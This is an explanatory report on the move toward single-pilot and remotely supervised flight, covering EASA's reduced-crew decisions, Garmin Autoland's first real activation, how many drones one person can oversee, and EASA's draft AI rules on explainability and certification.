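EASA accepted the conclusion and said it would not explore the idea again until cockpit technology had developed further. Its rulemaking now focuses on introducing such technology while two pilots are still flying. In the longer term, EASA envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, but manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits with data from normal two-pilot flights. This order makes sense because a second pilot would be there if the monitoring failed.

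In January 2025, before the study ended, EASA delayed its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described the June conclusion as "not unexpected".

Manufacturers had argued that existing cockpit automation could support a pilot flying alone for long periods. One suggested that cabin crew visit regularly to check that the pilot was well. The researchers thought such visits could help but might come too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. After EASA's announcement, AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research. The article also said that the pause followed strong union opposition, although EASA gave a technical explanation.

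Pilots' unions welcomed the result but did not consider the matter settled. The European Cockpit Association thought the idea had stalled for the time being, according to FLYER. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributed to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, a statement that called the study "not a final verdict" and warned against compromising safety for commercial convenience. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* later announced that the transport workers' federation was joining the campaign on behalf of cabin crew, engineers, air traffic controllers and others. Neither the unions, which have members' jobs to protect, nor the manufacturers, which have aircraft to sell, are neutral judges of the evidence.

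In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets alone, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). If many operators ignored those rules, their record is weak evidence of how safe single-pilot flight would be for operators who followed them.

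### Emergency automatic landing

Many small aircraft have only one pilot, and passengers may be helpless if that pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland can take over in such an emergency. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts messages to controllers and other pilots, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure.

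Garmin Autoland was first certified in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but only one activation in a real emergency had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

That activation took place on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Autoland switched itself on and landed the aeroplane safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

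Both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, they chose to leave the system on because they were above mountains in cloud and icing conditions and did not know why the pressure had dropped. They watched its performance and were ready to take back control. The operator also said the pilots could not keep some of the system's functions on and fly the rest themselves.

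The event is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in real and difficult conditions, but weaker evidence that pilots are unnecessary, since two were supervising. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still pass a single test half the time.

Communication with the ground went less well, because the automatic broadcasts wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation". According to the FAA statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and made other traffic wait. This response was safe, but a controller at a busy airport might need to know whether someone on board could still follow an instruction.

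Autoland also has an easier standard to meet than a system meant to replace pilots. If the only pilot has collapsed, even a system that sometimes fails greatly improves the passengers' chances of survival. An airline that wanted to replace a healthy crew would have to show that its automation was at least as safe as that crew, including on flights where something unexpected happens.

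## How can a person on the ground oversee one or many aircraft?

A remote pilot can't feel an engine shudder or look out of the window, so nearly everything the pilot knows about the flight arrives over a data link. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the international standard for this equipment, calls it the command and control (C2) link. It carries commands up to the aircraft and the aircraft's status down to the pilot, and it may also relay calls to air traffic control. The person on the ground may not be a pilot, since the proposed US rule would give the job to a "flight coordinator" without a pilot certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

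### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a large cargo drone and a light aircraft are on converging paths. The drone first has to detect the other aircraft and send the data to the ground. The NASA simulation in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, gave drones a detection range of 8 nautical miles by radar, or 15 for aircraft that broadcast their position. Two aircraft closing at 480 knots cover 8 nautical miles in one minute. The link adds little delay, since even a signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes only about a quarter of a second each way.

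Software then predicts both paths and alerts the pilot. The simulated system gave a yellow alert about 55 seconds before the aircraft would enter a protective buffer around the drone, and a red one at 25 seconds.

The pilot next diagnoses the problem, working out which aircraft is in trouble and which headings or heights are safe. A pilot who is looking at a different aircraft must first switch the display, which took pilots in the simulation two or three seconds.

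Then the pilot sends a command. After a yellow alert, pilots were supposed to agree on the turn with a controller first, and they took 18 seconds on average to send the command. After a red alert, they could turn first and call afterwards, and the average was 10 seconds. The radio call probably explains most of the difference, since calls in the same experiment lasted about 8 seconds (Saephan and Sadler, 2025, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*).

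Finally, the pilot has to confirm that the drone has turned and that the danger has passed. The simulated system had no sound for "clear of conflict", so pilots had to notice for themselves when the danger had passed. Aircraft came too close three times in the study, twice because a pilot had returned to the original course too soon.

### Time available and time needed

A pilot has plenty of time to respond to one approaching aircraft in 55 seconds, but the margin shrinks when two of the pilot's drones each meet another aircraft at the same moment. This timeline uses the average response times that Monk and colleagues measured.

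| Seconds after both yellow alerts | Event | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot starts with the drone already on the main display | 55 |
| 17 | The pilot sends it a command | 38 |
| 30 | The pilot sends a command to the second drone, just as its red alert is due | 25 |
| 55 | A drone that has received no command comes too close | 0 |

After the command, the drone still has to turn in the remaining seconds. If every further drone took another 13 seconds, the third command would go out at 43 seconds and the fourth at 56, one second too late. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment never had more than two conflicts at once. Some pilots were also several seconds slower than the average, as the standard deviation for the second command was about 9 seconds.

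A small delivery drone may have much less time. If its sensor first detects a helicopter one nautical mile away and the two are closing at 120 knots, they will meet in 30 seconds. One person could probably handle one such encounter, but not two at once. This is a strong reason to let the drone avoid traffic by itself and leave slower decisions to the supervisor, such as whether to keep flying as the weather worsens.

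### When the link fails

All of these steps require a working command and control link. Under ICAO's definition, a brief interruption becomes a lost link once the pilot has been unable to manage the flight for longer than a set "decision time". A 2020 working paper for ICAO proposed a decision time of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere, according to *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues. At 160 knots, an aircraft covers almost 11 nautical miles in four minutes.

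Sakakeeny and colleagues describe what should follow:

1. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers that it has lost its link.
2. It generally continues on its route for a set period, so that controllers can notice and move other traffic.
3. It starts the next part of its stored plan, which might be to carry on, circle at a chosen point or divert to another airport.
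4. If the link returns, the pilot and the controller agree how the aircraft will rejoin normal traffic. Under ICAO's standard, the aircraft can't go back to normal control until the remote pilot takes some action.

An aircraft's response to a lost link has to be automatic because the pilot can't send it a decision. Someone must choose the response in advance and load it into the aircraft. Every remotely overseen aircraft must therefore be able to fly without oversight for a time, perhaps all the way to landing. Nobody can correct a mistake in the stored plan while the link is down.

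Landing is especially difficult. In their simulations, Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed the aircraft would need the most demanding class of instrument landing system, which lets a crew land without seeing the runway. Only one runway end at their chosen airport, Fort Worth Alliance in Texas, had it. No landing system was yet certified for routine use without a pilot on board.

A lost-link plan must also be predictable, since controllers have to move other aircraft out of the way, but a simple route can still pass through busy airspace. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 cargo flights through traffic recorded one morning in January 2022, assuming that no aircraft took avoiding action. Under the standard procedure, aircraft from Shreveport flew directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports, and each came within 3 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of a median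 of six other aircraft. A detour around the busy area reduced the median to three. Controllers or other pilots would have had to resolve these conflicts, so the counts mainly measure the disruption that one aircraft that has lost its link could cause, rather than predicted collisions.

The proposed US rule for BVLOS flight would require operators to have lost-link procedures too, according to Pillsbury.

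### How many aircraft can one person oversee?

Companies want each supervisor to oversee many aircraft, partly to spread the cost of wages. By November 2024, five US operators had certificates to deliver packages in limited areas with each remote pilot overseeing several drones, according to Saephan and Sadler.

The usual estimate of the limit is called fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed it for ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones:

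aircraft per supervisor = 1 + (time an aircraft can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes).

If each aircraft can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise 1 + 9 ÷ 1 = 10 aircraft. While the supervisor helps one, the other nine fly on their own.

A supervisor could oversee at most ten such aircraft, because ten would keep them busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time, which would allow seven aircraft. Saephan and Sadler cite another study in which performance also fell when people were busy less than 40% of the time, so a supervisor with fewer than four aircraft might perform worse too.

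The formula also assumes that help starts as soon as an aircraft needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the length of each intervention. With an average wait of one minute, the example becomes 1 + 9 ÷ 2, or 5.5 aircraft. In their simulation of military drones, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The largest part of the wait was the time before supervisors realised that an aircraft needed them. Capacity still fell by 36% with more automation, when the drones acted by themselves unless the supervisor objected.

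The number of aircraft one person can oversee also depends on trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. A supervisor who doubts the 9-minute figure and checks each aircraft after 4 minutes can look after only five. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

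The inputs to fan-out can be hard to determine even for one fleet. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for an experiment. Pilots took about 5 seconds to acknowledge a take-off, 38 to take manual control and 51 to replan a route, and each drone needed attention on average every 263 seconds of its flight. Those figures give a limit of roughly 9 to 12 drones, but needing more manual control on a windy day would lower it.

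### Storms and outages

Fan-out works best when aircraft need help at different times. A thunderstorm can make all ten drones in the example need new routes at once. The supervisor helps the first immediately, but the last waits nine minutes. If each drone has only enough battery to wait five minutes for a finished route, the supervisor can save only five from an emergency landing, a problem that the day's average workload would barely show.

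When one pilot handles the radio for many aircraft, calls queue up even in good weather. Saephan and Sadler simulated one pilot making the routine radio calls for a fleet of air taxis around San Francisco, using call lengths from an earlier experiment with human pilots.

| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Average wait for a call to start | Longest queue in a half-hour run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
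| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the wait almost ten times as long. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have talked for more than 11 minutes without a break. The simulation also understated the workload because it allowed no time for switching between aircraft. Some of the less busy runs had longer queues than typical runs because their calls came in clusters, so a regulator who looked only at the share of time the pilot was busy could miss dangerous periods.

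A company can avoid the queue by giving the supervisor one command for the whole fleet, such as a button that stops further departures. That helps in a storm but may be useless in a network outage, when the command can't reach drones already in the air. Those drones would all start their lost-link procedures at once. A procedure that brings one drone home safely might not work for 20 that arrive at the same site within a minute, so an operator would need to test the procedures together.

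### What happened when people tried it

The main experiments gave people simulated aircraft and very different jobs.

| Experiment | Participants | Aircraft per person | Workload | Errors and missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 15 drone pilots, mostly with military experience | 1, 3 or 5 | Rose with the number of aircraft | Aircraft came too close in 3 of 265 conflicts, once because of a late response |
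| The experiment behind Saephan and Sadler's simulation | 12 licensed pilots | 4 or 12 | Close to the top of the scale with 12 | Wrong callsigns and radio frequencies were common with both 4 and 12 |
| Adams and colleagues | 6 pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company | About 30, then 62 or 90 on average | Normal, and light in the pilots' own view | Several pilots were slow to react to bad weather or missed it |

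In the NASA study by Monk and colleagues, pilots protected the aircraft but fell behind on other work. At each task, they let a drone circle 16 seconds longer than planned when they had one drone and 214 seconds longer when they had five. They received alerts about approaching traffic but not about finished tasks. They said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. There were too few close encounters to show whether managing five was less safe than managing one.

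The trial with Wing's pilots reached a much higher ratio of drones to pilots. For *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) used Wing's own control screens and estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. They had expected monitoring work to grow with the logarithm of the number of drones, so that going from 30 to 90 would add only about 20%. Even that model predicted overload in every condition, but no overload occurred. They concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

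That conclusion is too strong for a trial of six pilots who each spent two hours in a simulator. All six also oversaw the larger fleet second, after practising with the smaller one. Software assigned the delivery orders, flew the 90 drones and could react to unexpected events by itself. The pilots could only stop new departures or tell drones to land, and the trial left out the landing command. They spent most of their time watching a map of crewed aircraft, a task that doesn't get much harder when there are more drones.

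The pilots' response to bad weather is the most worrying result. Near the end of each hour, a line of text on the screen changed to show high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause the fleet. In the session with about 30 drones, four of the six failed a check about two minutes later, most likely because they hadn't noticed the change. Three failed another check more than three minutes after that. Only one did so in the second session, when the pilots knew what might happen. They answered more than 92% of all questions about the situation correctly, but most questions came when nothing needed to change.

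The text stood in for Wing's real weather tools, which might have done better. But these pilots missed the event even though they had plenty of spare attention, much as Cummings and Mitchell would have predicted. The limits of human monitoring in the cockpit also apply on the ground.

This work does not establish a single safe ratio of aircraft to supervisors. Aerospace America reported that NASA researchers at Langley found supervisors could focus on only one problem at a time and thought that going from 4 aircraft to 10 would fundamentally change the task. The supervisors judged the change from static pictures of a 10-aircraft display, so this finding reflects their expectations rather than their performance. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depended on what the operator was asked to do. Similarly, Commercial UAV News reported that research presented to a NASA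 working group in 2025 found that workload depended mainly on how much operators had to communicate, not on how many aircraft they had.

### Effective and nominal oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a better test than the ratio of aircraft to supervisors. They also expect an overseer to understand enough to recognise when to act, so a remote supervisor needs competence as well as information, authority and time. If any of these four is missing, the oversight is only nominal.

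Supervisors need to be able to handle rare failures as well as normal shifts. The Wing pilots did much better in their second spell of bad weather, which suggests that regular drills would help. Information also has to attract the supervisor's attention. A weather report that changes silently is legally available to the supervisor, but the supervisor is much more likely to respond to an alarm.

Authority means that the supervisor can stop a flight without asking a manager, and that the available commands fit the problem. A button that prevents new departures won't stop a drone already heading for a crane. The supervisor also needs enough time. An operator should have to show that a slow but competent supervisor can finish responding before harm occurs, even when several aircraft need help at once, and average response times aren't sufficient evidence of this.

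Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The supervisor with 20 stop buttons and four seconds of warning is an example. More training wouldn't help much. The company would have to provide earlier warnings, assign each supervisor fewer aircraft or let software handle the emergency.

Oversight can also happen after the flight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from the slower work of looking for patterns across many uses of a system and correcting its design. An engineer who reviews a month of deliveries might find that the drones keep misjudging one kind of tree, and would have days rather than seconds to act. For a fleet with 90 drones per pilot, such reviews probably prevent more accidents than the person watching the screen does.

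Regulators could test real-time oversight directly by having operators insert simulated faults into ordinary shifts without warning and recording how many the supervisors catch in time. The Wing trial came close to this, but its pilots knew they were in an experiment and had been told roughly when the weather report would update.

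## What would Europe's draft AI rules require an aircraft system to explain?

A supervisor who has enough time to intervene also needs to know what the aircraft's software is doing and why. EASA has drafted rules that would require companies that use AI in aviation to supply this information. EASA drafted them in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems.

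Three of those requirements concern explanations and oversight. Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits and being able to override or stop it.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

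None of these three articles applies directly to an aircraft. The Act leaves aviation to its existing authorities. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. The Commission does not have to copy those requirements. A drone maker would still seek approval from an aviation authority and follow the version of the requirements in aviation rules.

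The original Article 108 covered the Commission's powers over aircraft design, drones and air traffic management but left out several others. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, made a "technical correction" that added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on aircrew and air operations. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording. The package appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

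The amendments also clarify that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count. An AI system that suggests a different cruising altitude to save fuel might therefore not count, but one that recommends where to land in an emergency almost certainly would.

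The high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay matters less for aircraft than for most products, because the requirements apply to aircraft makers only once aviation rules include them, and those rules will have their own start dates.

EASA plans to develop its AI rules in four parts, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first two produce a general framework and accepted ways of complying with it. The other two adapt the existing rules for each part of aviation, including the EU's drone operating rules and its framework for air taxis.

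### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal blog post about EASA's latest draft guidance, describes the sublevels. The examples in this table are illustrative and all involve a storm on the route.

| Level | What the AI could do | What the human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Organise the flight's radar recordings for later study | Everything |
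| 1A: help with perceiving | Highlight the most dangerous clouds on the pilot's map | Everything |
| 1B: help with deciding | Recommend an airport to divert to | Everything |
| 2A: cooperation | Fly to the airport the pilot chose, picking its own way around the storm | The goal, and whether to override the system |
| 2B: collaboration | Work out the diversion together with the pilot and take over some of the tasks | Can override the system, but shares some decisions with it |
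| 3A: advanced automation with a safeguard | Divert a cargo drone and alert a remote supervisor if it needs help | Whether to step in after an alert |
| 3B: advanced automation without one | Divert and land with nobody able to intervene | Nothing during the flight |

Moving from Level 1B to 2A is like moving from approving a parcel drop to monitoring it, because at 2A the system acts even if the pilot does nothing. From Level 3 on, the system has full authority, and the human is at most a backup.

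EASA also considers the safety impact of a failure when it decides how much evidence to ask for, because these levels don't measure danger. Bad advice from a Level 1B system could send an airliner to a runway that is too short, while a 3B system might only decide when a small drone returns to its charger.

The levels also don't match the legal definition of an autonomous operation. A Level 3A cargo drone is not legally autonomous if its supervisor can take over. A legally autonomous drone may also contain no AI, and EASA's AI rules would then not apply to it.

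EASA's examples are mostly at the lower levels. An early draft of its 2024 guidance covered a camera system that guides landings, a tool that suggests radio frequencies, and Proxima, a virtual case in which a pilot and an AI work as a team. According to the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, the crew in one flight example from the 2024 guidance monitors the system and can override or disconnect it at any time.

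### The November 2025 proposal

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It consulted on them for three months and said they would help prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming" (Levels 1 and 2), according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

The proposal sets general requirements for all of aviation and does not yet change the specific rules for pilots, airlines or drones. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article with comments from EASA, pilots and training companies, EASA described two limits on what the proposal would allow, one of which is an initial cap on criticality, meaning how serious the consequences of a failure could be.

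The draft rules would also ban safety-related systems from learning during operations. A delivery drone could not adjust its own model after a bad landing. Engineers would have to retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. This would slow improvements, but the drone would keep flying with the version the authority approved.

AI assurance makes up much of the proposal. A company would have to define the conditions in which its system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and keep the data sets independent of each other. Suppose engineers train a storm-prediction model on radar images taken every five minutes and set aside every tenth image for testing. Each test image would be almost identical to its neighbours in the training set, so the model could score well by memorising those storms. Testing it on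 different storms would be a much better measure of how well it predicts new ones.

The human-factors requirements concern whether people can use the system properly. They include explanations during the flight, because EASA wants operators to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. The 2024 guidance also covers how the human and the system communicate, and how they should handle errors and failures.

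An ethics assessment covers less obvious risks. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists unfair bias, privacy, people becoming attached to an AI, and the loss of human skills. Bainbridge described this loss of skills long ago, and an explanation on a screen would not restore a pilot's lost skills.

### Who needs an explanation

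The terms of reference base the new rules on Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, the non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning. It separates explanations for people who use a system during a flight from those for people who build it or examine its behaviour afterwards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: for developers, for end users, and for governance and maintenance after the operation.

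| Audience | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or remote supervisor | What the system recommends or is doing, the main reason, and any doubt about it | In time to act |
| Engineers and certifiers | How the system learned, where it works and how often it is wrong | Before approval and after each significant change |
| The operator's safety staff | Whether performance is getting worse or the same mistake keeps recurring | Throughout the system's service |
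| Accident investigators | What the system received, calculated and displayed, and what the human did | After the event |

Under EASA's guidance, the company seeking approval must determine which outputs need an explanation. It chooses the level of detail to suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing to suit the situation's urgency. Users should be able to request more detail. The guidance sets no universal timing or length for explanations, and a universal standard would probably not work, because a message that suits a calm cruise could be far too long during an engine fire.

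Under the guidance, the system should also indicate a confidence level for its output and detect when its inputs are outside the conditions it was designed for. These warnings are arguably more useful than reasons, because a pilot who sees either one knows to rely less on the system without having to understand the model.

EASA told Halldale that companies would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Even if the explanation during the flight was poor, an investigator could use the records to compare what the system displayed with the data it had received.

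### An example: choosing an airport

Suppose a passenger on an airliner has a suspected heart attack. Airport A is 25 minutes away and Airport B is 34 minutes away. A Level 1B system recommends B because a thunderstorm may close A before the aircraft arrives. If the aircraft headed for A and the airport closed, it would have to continue to B and would land 60 minutes after the decision.

The system's learned part estimates a 40% chance that A will close. The rest is ordinary arithmetic:

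expected time if the crew tries A first = 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes.

B has clear weather, so the expected time there is 34 minutes. The crew could see a message such as "Divert to B, 34 minutes. A is 9 minutes closer but has a 40% risk of closing." The message includes the recommendation, the alternative and the fact the choice depends on.

A crew member who asks for more detail could see the age of the weather data, the fuel left on landing and the point at which the advice would change. In this case, A becomes the better choice if its risk of closing is below about 26%. The pilot can compare that figure with other evidence. If the controller at A reports that the storm is moving away, for example, the pilot has a good reason to overrule the system. A list of the model's thousands of internal values would be more complete but would not help anyone decide.

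The message also has to arrive before the routes to A and B separate. If that happens in three minutes, the pilots need the short version immediately, because they also have to talk to the cabin crew and air traffic control. If there is a fire on board, the system should probably show the nearest suitable runway first and give the reasons later.

If engineers trained and tested the storm model only on European weather, the system should warn the crew when the aircraft is flying near a tropical cyclone. The model might still calculate a figure of 40%, but with little evidence to support it. Showing both airports without a recommendation would be safer than displaying a precise number and a convincing reason.

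After the flight, a useful record would include the weather and fuel data, both options, the 40% estimate, the software version, what the screen displayed and when, and what the crew did. A single record can't show whether 40% was a good estimate, because the storm either closed the airport or didn't. Across 100 flights with the same estimate, the airport should have closed on about 40. If it closed on only 15, the model's estimates were too high, and crews should generally have tried the nearer airport. The company could find this error from the records even if every crew had found the explanations clear.

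In this example, the designers made the system easier to explain by using the learned model only for the storm estimate. If one large neural network had chosen the airport directly, the engineers would need another method to find out what determined the output, and the reasons displayed might not be the actual ones.

The same system could be at Level 2 if it changed the route itself and let the crew cancel the change. The crew would then need to know about the change before it happened, or at least in time to undo it. As the system gains authority, its explanation has to make up for the human not having made the decision.

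### When the human is remote or absent

The 2025 proposal covers AI only up to Level 2. It does not ban more advanced AI, but a company could not use the proposal to show that an air taxi with no human able to intervene was acceptable. The limit reflects how far off EASA thought such systems were. In October 2024, EASA was aiming to implement Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. That timeline is now two years old and did not cover small delivery drones, which could reach Level 3 much sooner.

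EASA has started to explore Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper*, which it published on 3 June 2026. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August and still described the issue as "proposed" in its September conference paper. Like Issue 02, the draft is non-binding guidance.

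mefby describes two new forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" does the watching that a human would otherwise do.

Remote oversight makes the explanation harder to write. The airliner's crew has followed the flight for hours and already knows about the storm and the fuel. A remote supervisor who was looking at other aircraft when the alert sounded needs to be told this background, but may have less time than the crew to read it. The alert should probably begin with the decision the supervisor has to make and the deadline, for example "Choose A or B within 90 seconds, or the aircraft will continue to B."

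What triggers the alert also matters. If the cargo drone alerts its supervisor only when its confidence is low, the supervisor won't hear about mistakes the drone makes with high confidence and can't correct them, however good its explanations are. EASA's guidance on monitoring the operating conditions addresses part of this problem, since unusual inputs can trigger an alert even when the model's confidence is high.

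When oversight is delegated to a system, that system needs signals it can check, such as the fuel that will remain on landing and the distance from the worst weather. Nobody needs a written explanation of the storms during the flight. The oversight system also needs its own data sources, because if it relied on the same faulty weather data as the system it oversees, it would approve the same bad decision.

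Other people would still need explanations. A controller has to know where the aircraft is going and whether it will accept instructions. Garmin Autoland's mistaken broadcast about its pilots showed that an automated system can give controllers wrong information. The operator's staff would need to know why the drone diverted before they allowed the next one to take the same route. Investigators would depend on the records because they would have no crew to interview.

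According to mefby, both forms of oversight are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. This is doubtful for delegated oversight, because Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons" and delegated oversight is carried out by a machine. EASA could argue that engineers oversee the aircraft indirectly when they design the monitor, review its records and decide whether the fleet may keep flying. It also has some freedom, since aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. But engineers who review records after a flight can't intervene during it. EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it doesn't answer that question in its conference paper.

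The draft would also let companies claim credit for accidents that an AI system prevents. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the lives it might save. Under the "net safety benefit" idea that mefby describes, a system shown to make flying safer could qualify for assurance requirements one level lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea is sensible in principle, but accidents that didn't happen are hard to count, as the argument over pilots' contribution to safety shows.

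### Objections and the second proposal

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach a decision.

Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3, and would leave AI with less authority than some conventional automation already has. For example, the Airbus that landed in the Hudson River automatically limited how far its pilots could raise the nose. The pilots' best reply is that engineers wrote the rules behind that protection and could inspect them. This makes their objection much stronger against a neural network that controls the aircraft than against one that estimates the weather for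 a fixed program.

The association also worries about systems that reach the limits of their design and stop answering, or make up an answer without telling the user. The warnings about confidence and operating conditions are supposed to prevent this. But these warnings also come from software, which a company would have to test on unfamiliar inputs as thoroughly as the system it protects. About two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey also had reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

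*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the proposal lacks a way to check whether the document governing an AI system is complete. ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation with a target date of December 2026, has the same gap. The rules for the diversion system might deal clearly with storms, fuel and runway length but omit that some airports close at night, so the system could recommend a closed airport.

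This criticism is fair, though it may be impossible to prove that any document covers everything an aircraft could meet. According to mefby, the newer draft treats it as impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system. Companies would instead define the conditions in which the system may operate and manage the remaining uncertainty. A missing rule about closing times could still cause trouble within those conditions, so companies would also need to check the records of ordinary flights for such gaps.

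EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* called the first proposal only a first step, and EASA planned the second for 2026. EASA's September 2026 list of recent AI work did not include the second proposal, so it had probably not been published by then. Until EASA publishes it, a drone operator can see what kinds of explanation EASA is likely to want, but not which approvals will depend on them or when.

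## Can a learned system be approved if nobody can explain its decisions?

An aviation authority has to judge all of a system's future decisions, so an on-screen explanation that can help a supervisor judge one decision is not enough. For conventional software, the authority relies on engineers who can account for every line of code. Nobody can account for a trained neural network this way, so a company that wants to use one has to find other evidence.

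### Tracing requirements to code

Companies normally develop airborne software under DO-178C, a standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. It has five levels of rigour, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software that has no effect on safety.

Suppose a cargo drone must stay above 500 feet while cruising. At Level A, engineers turn this into a high-level software requirement, perhaps to check the height ten times a second and command a climb if the drone is too low. They then write low-level requirements for details such as what the software does if a height reading is missing. Programmers write code for each low-level requirement, and testers try the code at 499, 500 and 501 feet.

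Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that code without a requirement counts as a defect even if it works correctly. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. If no test runs the code that handles a missing height reading, for example, they have either forgotten a test or written code they don't need.

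None of this produces a failure probability for the software; engineers calculate those only for hardware. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the standards deliberately avoid such figures for software and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct mistakes.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose the drone uses a camera and a neural network to find a clear place to land. Engineers can still write the requirement that it must detect people on the ground. But training, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights, the thousands of numbers it uses to turn an image into an answer. The only explanation an inspector can get for a weight's value is that training produced it. The FAA accepts in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, that nobody can trace these weights to higher-level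 requirements.

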